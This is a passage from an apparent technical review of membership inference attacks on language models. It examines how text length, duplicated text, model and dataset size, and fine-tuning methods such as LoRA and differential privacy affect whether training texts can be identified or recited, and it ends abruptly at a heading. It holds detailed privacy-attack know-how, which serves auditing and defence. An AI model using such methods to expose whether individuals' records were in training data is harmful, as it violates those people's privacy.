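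Hayes and colleagues found a similar pattern in web texts. They trained many versions of a 140-million-parameter model and estimated how often LiRA would correctly identify each text when it was a member. They then compared the 1,000 most exposed texts, the 1,000 least exposed and the 1,000 for which the attack was closest to random guessing. The most exposed texts tended to be longer and to contain more distinctive words, and they were more likely to include characters or words that the model's vocabulary did not cover.

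These comparisons are useful because all the texts went through the same training. But they do not isolate the effect of length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a rare word or an odd symbol. The web texts also averaged about 400 tokens, so even a relatively short one could be much longer than a one-line review.

### Comparing reviews with tweets

Sun, Wu and Zhang (2024) compared eight datasets, rather than texts within one dataset, in *On Active Privacy Auditing in Supervised Fine-tuning for White-Box Language Models*. Their auditing method, PARSING, trains an attack on a model's internal outputs and gradients during fine-tuning. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of members and the share of non-members that the attack classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

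They concluded that long texts are easier to identify than short ones when the tasks are similar. The table shows the three pairs of similar tasks for GPT-2 XL.

| Task | Longer texts, according to the study | Short texts, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews: 0.723 | Sentiment140 tweets: 0.683 |
| Topic or type of sentence | PubMed RCT: 0.741 | AG News: 0.700 |
| Finding names and terms | BC5CDR: 0.742 | CoNLL-2003: 0.721 |

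However, the labels "long" and "short" are unreliable. PubMed RCT is classed as long, but it consists of single sentences from the abstracts of medical trials. These sentences are probably no longer than the items in AG News. If we count PubMed RCT as short, a dataset of short texts is among the most exposed in the study, and is more exposed than Yelp.

Sun and colleagues describe the Yelp reviews as a mixture of short and long texts, but they limited every input to 128 tokens. The comparison of Yelp with Sentiment140 is therefore between reviews of at most 128 tokens and tweets. The gap of 0.040 seems to be more than chance, because it was larger than the variation between repeated runs and Yelp was also more exposed in the two smaller GPT-2 models, by 0.040 and 0.021.

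But the sentiment models were classifiers, so longer texts did not give the attack more losses to measure. Something else must explain the gap, perhaps differences in vocabulary or in how hard the labels are to predict. The researchers say the data and the model's design could have influenced the pattern.

### An attack that works best at 32 tokens

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest apparent evidence that short texts are exposed. Its attack uses attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it processes the next one. It measures how these weights change from layer to layer and trains a classifier to tell members from non-members.

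They tested it on five models with 7 billion to 66 billion parameters, using WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages. The table gives averages over the models.

| Measure | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttenMIA, members caught at 1% false positives | 87.3% | 70.1% | 48.9% |
| AttenMIA, AUC | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.948 |
| Loss threshold, AUC | 0.659 | 0.638 | 0.675 |
| Min-K%, AUC | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.712 |

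Zaree and colleagues suggest that signs of memorisation are more concentrated in short passages and that longer ones add noise. But the two simpler attacks did slightly better at 128 tokens than at 32.

The main problem is that WikiMIA's members come from articles written before the models were trained, and its non-members from articles about later events. An attack can therefore separate them partly by subject. Hayes and colleagues list the study that introduced WikiMIA among those whose high scores are unreliable for this reason. AttenMIA is especially likely to benefit from this difference because it learns from labelled passages in the same dataset.

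Results on another benchmark, MIMIR, support this explanation. MIMIR takes both members and non-members from the Pile, the collection of texts used to train the Pythia models. On MIMIR's Wikipedia passages, AttenMIA had an AUC of 0.61 against the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. On WikiMIA, its AUC against the same model was 0.989 at 32 tokens and 0.928 at 128. Most of its success on WikiMIA therefore probably doesn't come from detecting whether the model was trained on the passages.

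The date difference could also explain why the attack does best on short passages. The opening of an article about an event often includes the event's date. If the 32-token passages are mostly openings, this date takes up a larger share of them than of longer passages.

The amount of data may matter too. The detection rates reported for the loss threshold are multiples of about 1/375 at 32 tokens and 1/99 at 128, which suggests there were about 375 members at 32 tokens and 99 at 128. AttenMIA takes several measurements from every attention head, or thousands of inputs for models of this size. With about a quarter as many passages to learn from, AttenMIA would probably do worse at 128 tokens even if length had no effect on the trace that training leaves.

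### Short texts and false accusations

Short texts can also seem easier to identify because attacks flag more of them, whether or not they are members. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example with independent tokens instead averages the token scores and flags any text whose average exceeds 0.25.

| Tokens | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | AUC at this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 21% | 0.59 |
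| 90 | 8% | 1% | 0.75 |

The attack is better at telling members from non-members among long texts than among short ones. It flags four times as many of the short members as of the long ones, but it also flags 21% of the short non-members, because averages over ten tokens vary so much. Short texts would therefore seem much more exposed to an auditor who looked only at members.

EZ-MIA may have the same problem, because its ratio can become extreme when a text has only a few error positions. The main tests by Ilić and colleagues used only 128-token sequences, so they cannot show how often this happens.

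Someone who wrote a short text that the developer never used is more likely to be wrongly identified as a contributor, but such errors don't mean that short texts leave larger traces in the model. An auditor can reduce these errors by using non-members of similar length to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. With these thresholds, an attack may identify far fewer short members than its overall detection rate suggests.

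### Why datasets of short texts can look vulnerable

A dataset of short texts can still be more exposed than a dataset of long ones, for reasons that often accompany shortness:

- **Few examples.** Short-text tasks can have small training sets, which are easier to overfit, because experts have to write or label each item.
- **Many passes.** If a developer trains for a fixed number of steps, a smaller dataset gets more passes. For example, 10,000 steps with 32 examples each would mean about 37 passes through CoLA but fewer than five through SST-2.
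- **Odd wording.** Linguists invent sentences to test unusual constructions, and short messages may contain slang, misspellings or codes. A model that predicts text has more to learn from these than from ordinary prose.
- **Unusual labels.** As in CoLA, a classifier may have to learn some labels from a single sentence.

None of these depends on length itself, and a dataset of a thousand long contracts could share them all.

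One possible cause depends directly on length, at least in models that predict text. Some training code averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so every token counts equally. Other code averages within each text first and then across texts, so each token in a 10-token text counts nine times as much as a token in a 90-token text. If the trace per token grew in proportion, it would be well above the threefold difference that the short text needs to be equally identifiable, and the short text would be easier to identify. This is a rough calculation, since training on one token also affects the others, and none of the studies above tests it. But it means that the answer could depend on how the training code averages the loss.

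These differences also explain how an attack can work better on a dataset of short texts than on one of long texts, even though the longer texts within the short-text dataset are easier to identify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has an AUC of 0.70 on a dataset of short texts used for many training passes, and 0.55 on a dataset of long texts used for one. Within the short-text dataset, the AUC might be 0.66 for the shorter half and 0.74 for the longer half. The comparison between datasets is relevant to a developer deciding which of two models is riskier. Someone who wants to know whether their one-line message is at more risk than a longer message in the same training data needs the comparison within one dataset.

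### An experiment that would isolate length

To measure the effect of length itself, researchers would have to assign it at random:

1. Collect 30,000 long documents from one source, with no near-duplicates.
2. Randomly assign each document a length of 10, 40 or 160 tokens, and keep only a passage of that length. Start each passage at a randomly chosen sentence, so that short passages are not all openings.
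3. Toss a coin for each passage to decide whether it goes into the training set. Repeat this for several dozen models, so that every passage is a member for some and a non-member for others.
4. Train on all three lengths together, with the same number of passes and without joining passages into longer sequences. Train one set of models with the loss averaged over tokens and another with the loss averaged over texts.
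5. Measure the AUC and the true positive rate at 1% false positives separately for each length, comparing members only with non-members of the same length.

Each model would have about 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members at each length, so an AUC near 0.5 would typically vary by only about 0.006 by chance. If the trace per token stayed at 0.1 and the tokens were independent, the AUCs would be 0.59, 0.67 and 0.81, from the shortest length to the longest. Short passages would be as identifiable as long ones only if the trace per token doubled each time the length fell by a factor of four. The researchers could check directly whether it does by comparing the trace on the first ten tokens of passages of every length.

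The same method would not work for classifiers, because cutting a review can remove the words that determine its label. Researchers could instead take one-sentence reviews and lengthen a random half of them with several neutral sentences, saying, for example, where the reviewer saw the film and who came along. Models trained without a review should predict its label equally well with or without the extra sentences, and the researchers would need to check this. Any remaining difference in AUC would then be due to length rather than to how hard the label is to predict.

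## What happens when the same text occurs more than once?

Extra copies of a text usually make it easier to detect as training data and make a language model more likely to reproduce it. They also make membership harder to define, because a short string can occur in many people's records, and removing one of those records may barely change the model.

### Copies and recitation

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on versions with duplicates removed, then had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.93% of the tokens the model wrote belonged to a 50-token string copied from C4. Removing repeated strings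 of at least 50 tokens cut this to 0.14%, and removing near-identical documents cut it to 0.19%. Neither change made the models worse at predicting unseen text overall.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a string that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a string that appeared once. They also generated a million passages from each of two models, one trained on the original C4 dataset and one on a deduplicated version. The first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from C4, and the second reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

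*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used a version of the 50-token recitation test on GPT-Neo models, with passages that had between 2 and 900 copies in the models' training data, the Pile. The share of matches rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. GPT-2, which had different training data, completed about 6% of the test passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the recitation therefore came from training on the passages rather than from their being easy to guess.

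When nobody has assigned the number of copies at random, comparing common passages with rare ones mixes the effect of repetition with other differences between the passages. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that passages that occur more often in the Pile tend to be easier to predict, even for two models not trained on the Pile.

### Inserting copies at random

The same paper describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers generated artificial sequences and inserted them into randomly chosen books in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They compared the model's loss on each sequence with a reference model's loss. The table shows the AUC for each sequence length and number of copies.

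| Length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Each figure comes from 500 members and 500 non-members, so the AUC of an attack that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of 0.018. Even with 1,000 copies, the 25-token sequences were detected only slightly better than chance.

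Length mattered more here than the square-root argument predicts. At 1,000 copies, the separation between members and non-members was about 4.7 times as large for 100 tokens as for 25, rather than the predicted twice as large. One possible reason is that the model needs several tokens of a sequence before it can predict the rest, and a short sequence has few tokens left by then. Consistent with this, giving the model the preceding 100 tokens of the book tended to help the attack on the two shorter lengths but made little difference to the longest.

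Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer copies in *Hubble*. They inserted texts into the 500-billion-token training data of an eight-billion-parameter model, again choosing the number of copies at random. For biographies generated from a template, the loss threshold had an AUC of 0.538 with one copy, 0.652 with four, 0.897 with 16 and 1.000 with 64. For 1,000-character passages from little-known books, it was 0.539 with one copy, 0.732 with 16 and 0.996 with 64.

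Their model was about six times as large as the one in the previous experiment and was trained on about a sixth as much data, so each copy made up a larger share of the data. Most of their texts were also longer. The number of copies needed for detection therefore depends on the model, the data and the text. The timing of the copies also matters. When Wei and colleagues put all the copies in the first quarter of a smaller model's training, the model had forgotten the texts by the end.

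### Exact counts for real sentences

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, studied copies that occur naturally. The study used OLMo 2 and Pythia models, whose pretraining collections are public, and an index that counts exact matches of a string in each collection. The main set of members was 10- to 16-word sentences from the middle of six novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby Dick*. Each sentence typically had tens of copies, because the collections contain many copies of each book. The counts are minimums, since even a different quotation mark prevents an exact match.

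Nik Khah created most of the non-members by replacing one word of a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house", and checking that the new sentence had no exact match. The table shows how well the loss threshold separated members from non-members for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

| Members | AUC |
|---|---|
| Novel sentences, 1–9 copies | 0.66 |
| Novel sentences, 10–99 copies | 0.59 |
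| Novel sentences, 100–999 copies | 0.57 |
| All novel sentences | 0.60 |
| Famous lines, median 1,192 copies | 0.83 |

Among sentences with 1 to 999 copies, those with more copies were not easier to detect. The sentences with the fewest copies had the highest AUC, though the differences could be due to chance. The attack did much better on the famous lines, which included openings of novels and quotations from *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address. But this test compared only twelve famous lines with ten edited versions, and the 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.65 to 0.98.

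### One sentence, two models

Famous lines differ from ordinary sentences in more than their number of copies. To separate copies from the difficulty of the sentence, Nik Khah gave each novel sentence to one OLMo 2 model and one Pythia model of similar size, and calculated two differences:

loss difference = (loss under OLMo 2) − (loss under Pythia)

copy difference = log(1 + copies in OLMo 2's data) − log(1 + copies in Pythia's data)

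If repeated copies of a sentence lower a model's loss on it, OLMo 2's loss relative to Pythia's should fall as the number of copies in OLMo 2's data rises relative to the number in Pythia's. A difficult sentence is difficult for both models, so comparing their losses should largely cancel out its difficulty. The method works only if the two collections contain the sentences in different proportions, which they do. For example, one sentence from *Moby Dick* had about 100 copies in OLMo 2's data and 10 in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories had 5 and 14.

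One model might also predict a particular author's text better for reasons unrelated to copies, so Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same novel. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the two differences was −0.084 for the pair of models with about seven billion parameters each and −0.065 for the pair with about 12 to 13 billion. A perfect inverse relationship would give −1, and no relationship would give 0. When Nik Khah shuffled the loss differences within each novel, correlations at least this strong occurred 1.6% of the time for the smaller pair and 6.7% for the larger.

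The copy difference therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. The copies may have left more of a trace than this suggests, because OLMo 2 and Pythia differ in many ways, which adds noise and weakens the correlation. In the earlier OLMo experiment, the comparison with a near-identical model had an AUC of 0.767 for documents inserted only once.

For famous lines, the design could not separate the effect of copies from the effect of whatever else makes a line famous. These lines were common in both collections, all of them were more common in OLMo 2's, and the difference in copies varied too little from line to line.

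### Changing the non-members

The original sentence had a lower loss than its edited version in at least 92% of pairs, typically by about 0.4 per token. If memorisation had caused this gap, it should have grown with the number of copies, but in the models with one and seven billion parameters it did not grow between 1 and 999 copies. The gap mostly reflected the original author's wording. Austen's "quite a week", for example, is more natural than the edited "rather a week". An evaluator who picked the sentence with the lower loss in each pair as the member would therefore be right more than 90% of the time without detecting any memorisation.

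The AUC of 0.60 on novel sentences is doubtful for the same reason. Of the 115 non-members, 102 were edits and 13 were unedited sentences with no exact match in OLMo 2's data. The median loss was 4.50 for the edits, 4.23 for the members and 3.64 for the unedited non-members. Thirteen sentences is a very small sample, and the model had probably trained on slightly different versions of them. Still, their losses are no evidence that the attack was detecting membership.

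The gap between originals and edits was larger for the famous lines and grew with model size, from 0.55 per token at one billion parameters to 0.79 at seven billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. The lines were the same for every model, so fame alone does not easily explain this growth. Nik Khah thinks memorisation explains it better.

Nik Khah then compared the famous lines with ordinary modern sentences written for the study. The AUC for the one-billion-parameter model rose from 0.83 to 0.94, although the model and the members were the same. The new sentences were harder to predict than the edits (median loss 3.57 versus 2.69), so the members stood out more. With only twelve lines, some of the increase could be due to chance. The 13-billion-parameter model separated the famous lines perfectly from both kinds of non-member.

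The study covers only English literary prose and models of up to 13 billion parameters. It ran the largest models at reduced numerical precision, which may have hidden part of the effect. It estimates that detection begins at around 1,000 copies, but fewer can be enough with other models, since Wei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.897 with 16 copies.

### Strings that recur by chance

Many people can independently write "a great film" or "patient denies chest pain", whereas copies of a sentence from *Moby Dick* all come from one source. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) measures how much of a song or book occurs in a training collection. It ignores matches of fewer than five words because strings that short often recur by coincidence.

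Longer strings recur too. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) measured what share of the 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive words or tokens) in texts held out from the Pile also occurred in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia text and 76.9% for GitHub code.

No single minimum match length works well for short texts. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives two example rules for identifying overlap with training data: a match of 50 characters for GPT-4 and of eight tokens for Llama 3. "Patient denies chest pain" has 25 characters, so the 50-character rule would miss it even if it were copied. "The patient denies chest pain or shortness of breath" has 52, so the rule would count it as a match even if the two notes containing it were about different patients.

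Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on notes in which "patient denies" occurs 2,000 times. The next word is "chest" in 400 notes, each about a different patient, and "handling" in one note, about a patient who denies handling parrots. For simplicity, assume that the model predicts the next word by counting, and that pretraining adds the equivalent of 100 more examples, of which 10 continue with "chest" and 0.1 with "handling". The table shows the effect of removing one patient's note.

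| Next word | Probability with the note | Probability without it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest | 410 / 2,100 = 0.1952 | 409 / 2,099 = 0.1949 | 0.002 |
| handling | 1.1 / 2,100 = 0.00052 | 0.1 / 2,099 = 0.00005 | 2.4 |

Removing one of the 400 notes about chest pain changes the model almost not at all. In the membership game, the model would train on the phrase whichever way the coin landed, so no attack on that phrase could do much better than guessing. An attacker could correctly conclude that the phrase occurred somewhere in the data, but not that a particular patient's note was there. The employer in the earlier example would have the same problem if the line about a missed appointment was standard wording.

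This protection depends on the copies coming from different people. If doctors copy one patient's unusual line into 20 notes, removing a single note leaves 19 copies. To measure what the model learned from that patient, an auditor would have to remove all 20.

Differential privacy for single notes has the same limitation because, as Kandpal and colleagues point out, the effects of duplicates can add up. If δ is negligible, one note can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, but k copies raise that limit to e^(kε). With ε = 2, three copies raise it from about 7.4 to 403.

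### Near-duplicates

Exact counts also miss copies with small changes. In a dataset of single news sentences, Lee and colleagues found two versions of a sentence about Cleveland that differed only by a comma. Their tool for removing repeated strings looked for matches of at least 50 tokens, and 90% of the texts were shorter than that, so it would have missed even exact copies of most sentences. A second tool, which looked for approximate matches between whole texts, identified 4.86% of the training sentences as near-duplicates. A hospital that removed only long repeated strings would leave all its repeated one-line notes in the dataset.

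Near-duplicates in the training data can make a text's membership almost as easy to infer as exact copies do. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books into which they had inserted 100-token sequences. With ten exact copies of each sequence, their attack had an AUC of 0.90. When they replaced four tokens in each copy except the original, the AUC fell only to 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, it was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Four replacements in a ten-token sentence would leave a much smaller share of the text unchanged.

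This creates another problem for Nik Khah's edited sentences. Each edit differs from a real sentence by only one or two words, so training on the real sentence probably lowered the loss on the edit too. Cooper and colleagues argue that a text is not a valid non-member if the training data contain a near-duplicate of it, which would rule out most of the edits. The comparison between OLMo 2 and Pythia avoids this problem because it does not use the edits, but its counts still leave out near-duplicates.

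Near-duplicates can also hide how much a model has memorised. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a GPT-Neo model on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some answers had four near-duplicates, each with one token changed. The average trace was 1.41 for unique records but only 0.50 for records with near-duplicates, because the model could learn much the same answer from the near-duplicates. Yet when asked the questions, the model came closer to reproducing the answers that had near-duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between its output and the correct answer was 0.36 for these records, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

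*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes a similar effect with email addresses. The researchers identified 177 addresses that models had memorised with help from other, overlapping text. When they removed text containing matching names and repeated that stage of training, the models no longer appeared to have memorised 167 of them. Deleting only the record that contained an address might therefore not have been enough to undo its memorisation.

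Deduplication has less effect on texts that were already unique. Zhang and colleagues found that it had little effect on the texts with the highest counterfactual memorisation. Kandpal and colleagues tested how well an attack could identify copied strings in a model's output. Deduplication greatly reduced copying, but the attack detected the remaining copied strings almost as well. When it used a reference model, its AUC was 0.88 before deduplication and 0.87 after.

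### Benchmark sentences in pretraining data

Text from public test datasets can have copies elsewhere that an evaluator does not know about. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that 14.4% of CoLA's test sentences and 11.0% of SST-2's test items occur in C4 when capitalization and punctuation are ignored. Some matches may be coincidences, since anyone could write a sentence as simple as CoLA's "They can sing".

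*Dolma* (2024) reports finding entire datasets from GLUE, the benchmark that includes CoLA and SST-2, in a three-trillion-token pretraining collection. But *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a search of four collections for 82 datasets found no sign of 67 of them.

These copies can cause the problem noted earlier for LT-MIA, where the pretrained reference has already learned the text. Suppose a model fine-tuned on the text of a CoLA sentence has an average loss of 2.5 per token on it. A reference model that never trained on the sentence might have a loss of 3.0, giving a score of 0.5. If pretraining had already lowered the reference's loss to 2.6, the score would be only 0.1, and the attack could miss a member.

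The attack could also make the opposite error and classify a sentence as fine-tuning data when it appeared only in the target model's pretraining data. If the reference model comes from another family and was never trained on the sentence, the target's loss may be unusually low by comparison.

The problem is probably smaller for classifiers, because the matches in C4 did not include the labels. A reference classifier would still have to learn each label from its own training data, though pretraining on the sentence might make that easier. None of the three searches measured the effect on membership attacks. When the pretraining data are public, an evaluator can look up each test sentence, as Nik Khah did, and report results separately for sentences with and without a match.

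## How do model size, dataset size and training method change the risk?

Larger models usually leak more about each example when trained on the same data. Adding training data usually makes each example harder to identify if the model stays the same. Both rules have exceptions, and in fine-tuned models the training method can matter more than model or dataset size.

### How much a model can memorise

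Morris and colleagues measured how much information a model can store by training small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added more sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

They then trained models on 64-token passages of web text with no duplicates, and attacked them with a loss threshold. For a given model, the attack became less successful as the number of passages grew. They fitted a curve to these results and used it to predict the attack's success on two larger models. The first column of the table is each model's estimated capacity divided by its number of training passages. The other columns give the F1 score, which combines the share of members caught with the share of flagged texts that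 are members. Guessing gives an F1 score of 0.5.

| Capacity per passage | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

The two models have similar scores when the capacity per passage is the same, even though one is more than 12 times as large as the other. The predictions were less accurate in the middle row, where they were 4 and 9 points too high.

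Morris and colleagues conclude that a loss threshold can't identify the average member when a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they say is true of all contemporary language models. At 100 tokens per parameter, the model's capacity is only about 2.3 bits per 64-token passage. But stronger attacks may still work, as comparing the model with a near-identical one did in the OLMo experiment. Attacks on unusual texts may also work.

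Fine-tuning datasets, at the other extreme, can be far smaller than a model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 124-million-parameter model can store about 446 million bits. CoLA has 8,551 training sentences of roughly ten tokens each, and 16 bits are enough to specify any token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Storing every sentence word for word would therefore take at most 1.4 million bits, or 0.3% of the capacity. A classifier needs to memorise only the labels, which at one bit each would take about 0.002% of the capacity.

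This shows that the model has enough capacity to memorise CoLA, but not that it does. Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training new models for up to a million steps, whereas fine-tuning is short and starts from a model that already stores a lot of information. A classifier also doesn't need to memorise a label it can predict from the sentence.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Hayes and colleagues used a stronger attack, LiRA with 128 reference models per target, on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When every model trained once on the same 8.3 million web texts, the attack identified more members as model size increased.

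Developers usually train larger models on more data, so Hayes and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the dataset grew in proportion to the model, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The risk varied unevenly across model sizes, although they had expected it to be about the same.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

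Some of this variation may come from training settings. Two other runs of the 140-million-parameter model had AUCs of 0.678 and 0.573 after one pass through the data. This difference of 0.105 is larger than many of the differences between model sizes. The researchers attribute it to different learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each update.

More data did not always reduce the risk. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for one pass on datasets of between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for very small and very large datasets. A model that sees 50,000 texts only once makes few updates, so it probably does not fit them closely. Fine-tuning datasets are often even smaller, but developers usually train on them for several passes.

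More fine-tuning data seems to lower the risk, though slowly. When Ilić and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Wikipedia text, the AUC of the EZ-MIA attack fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training sequences to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000.

For classifiers, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, derive a more specific rule. They analyse a simple classifier that averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the most similar average. With S examples per class, one example's effect on the average shrinks in proportion to 1/S, while the random variation from the other examples shrinks only in proportion to 1/√S. An example's effect relative to that variation therefore also falls as 1/√S. For large S, this gives

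true positive rate − false positive rate ≈ constant / √S

If an attack catches 11% of members at a 1% false positive rate when the model is trained on 100 examples per class, it should catch about 6% when the model is trained on 400. Tobaben and colleagues found the same kind of power law, a straight line on a logarithmic plot, in experiments with fine-tuned classifiers. But those experiments all used images, so they do not establish how quickly the risk falls for text.

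The results from the Qwen model suggest a slower fall. With 25 times as much data, the separation between members and non-members implied by those AUCs fell by a factor of about 1.9, whereas an inverse square root would give a factor of 5. This is not a direct test of the rule, because the Qwen model predicts text and has no classes.

CoLA has about 6,000 acceptable sentences and 2,600 unacceptable ones, so the rule would predict more risk for the unacceptable sentences. Shachor and colleagues did find these easier to identify as training data, but the labels of unacceptable sentences may also be harder to predict, which would have the same effect.

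A large dataset may not protect everyone in it. In the image experiments, the risk to the most exposed example fell more slowly than the risk to most others as the dataset grew. Tobaben and colleagues estimate that protecting the most exposed examples adequately would take an extremely large dataset.

### More passes and smaller batches

Repeated passes through the data generally raise the risk. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the AUC against the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. Repetition also raised the AUC when the total number of tokens processed was the same. The AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained once on a full dataset and 0.744 against the same design trained twice on half the data.

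More passes over the training data also increase the risk in fine-tuning. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on XSum news articles, their attack identified 54.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate after one pass and 90.2% after three. The gap between training and test loss grew with each pass.

The risk does not always keep rising with more training passes, though. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 for 40 passes on the PubMed RCT sentences, the accuracy of their attack peaked and then slowly declined. Hayes and colleagues found that, at very low false positive rates, their attack sometimes identified fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones. An auditor who tests only the final model could therefore miss a higher risk in an earlier version that the developer also released.

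Batch size, the number of training examples used for each update, also affects the risk. A pass through CoLA takes 535 updates with batches of 16 but only 34 with batches of 256. Amit and colleagues trained classifiers for ten passes with batch sizes from 16 to 256, and found that larger batches made attacks less successful. They adjusted the learning rate so that the classifiers for each task reached about the same test accuracy, so the lower risk was not just a result of worse classifiers. Sun and colleagues also found less leakage with larger batches.

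### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same 128-token sequences from XSum. The table shows how many members EZ-MIA caught.

| Model | Method | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
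| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA greatly reduced the risk for all three models. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than model size, which is true of the AUC. But size also matters a lot at the strictest threshold, where the attack identified 33.1% of members for the small GPT-2 and 98.1% for Llama-2 after full fine-tuning.

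The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of LoRA. For GPT-2-XL and Llama-2, both methods used the same learning rate, but LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. The LoRA models may therefore have learned less from the data in general, as well as memorising less of it. A fairer test would compare models that perform equally well on unseen text.

The benefit also depends on the dataset. On AG News, EZ-MIA identified 46.7% of members for Llama-2 fine-tuned with LoRA, compared with 39.4% for the fully fine-tuned small GPT-2.

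### Tweets and one-sentence reviews

Amit and colleagues provide a better comparison because they also report how accurate the models were. They trained classifiers on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and on about 13,000 tweets labelled as hateful or not. The table shows their results for RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters.

| Method | Reviews: AUC | Reviews: accuracy | Tweets: AUC | Tweets: accuracy |
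|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.630 | 89.3% | 0.798 | 79.1% |
| Smaller, distilled model | 0.673 | 86.1% | 0.736 | 78.2% |
| Pruning after training | 0.596 | 85.7% | 0.671 | 69.3% |
| Pruning during training | 0.578 | 84.2% | 0.580 | 74.5% |
| LoRA | 0.580 | 88.2% | 0.582 | 79.8% |
| Full fine-tuning with differential privacy (ε = 2) | 0.526 | 87.1% | 0.543 | 72.4% |
| LoRA with differential privacy (ε = 2) | 0.526 | 87.4% | 0.536 | 74.0% |

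LoRA had the best results among the methods without differential privacy. On tweets, it lowered the attack's AUC from 0.798 to 0.582 and was slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning. On reviews, it was about one percentage point less accurate. This is good evidence that LoRA can reduce the risk without making a classifier much worse.

Fully fine-tuned RoBERTa was much more vulnerable to membership inference when trained on tweets than on reviews, though both are short. Its test accuracy was also about ten points lower on tweets. If it fitted nearly all its training labels in both cases, as Amit and colleagues say such models often do, the gap between its training and test accuracy was about 21 points on tweets and 11 on reviews.

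A smaller model was not always safer. The distilled model, trained to imitate a larger one, has about two-thirds as many parameters as RoBERTa but was more exposed on reviews. When Amit and colleagues pruned a model after training by deleting the smallest 30% of its weights, the risk fell, but accuracy on tweets dropped by almost ten points. Pruning during training, combined with a penalty on overconfident answers, gave better results.

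Attacks on models trained with differential privacy had the lowest AUCs, which may be no better than guessing. Amit and colleagues, like Shachor and colleagues, kept the best of many attacks in each run, so even guessing would score above 0.5. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the best of 30 independent guessing attacks would average an AUC of about 0.526. Differential privacy lowered accuracy by about two points on reviews and five to seven on tweets.

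Even the attack with an AUC of 0.798 caught only 2.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

### What LoRA still leaks

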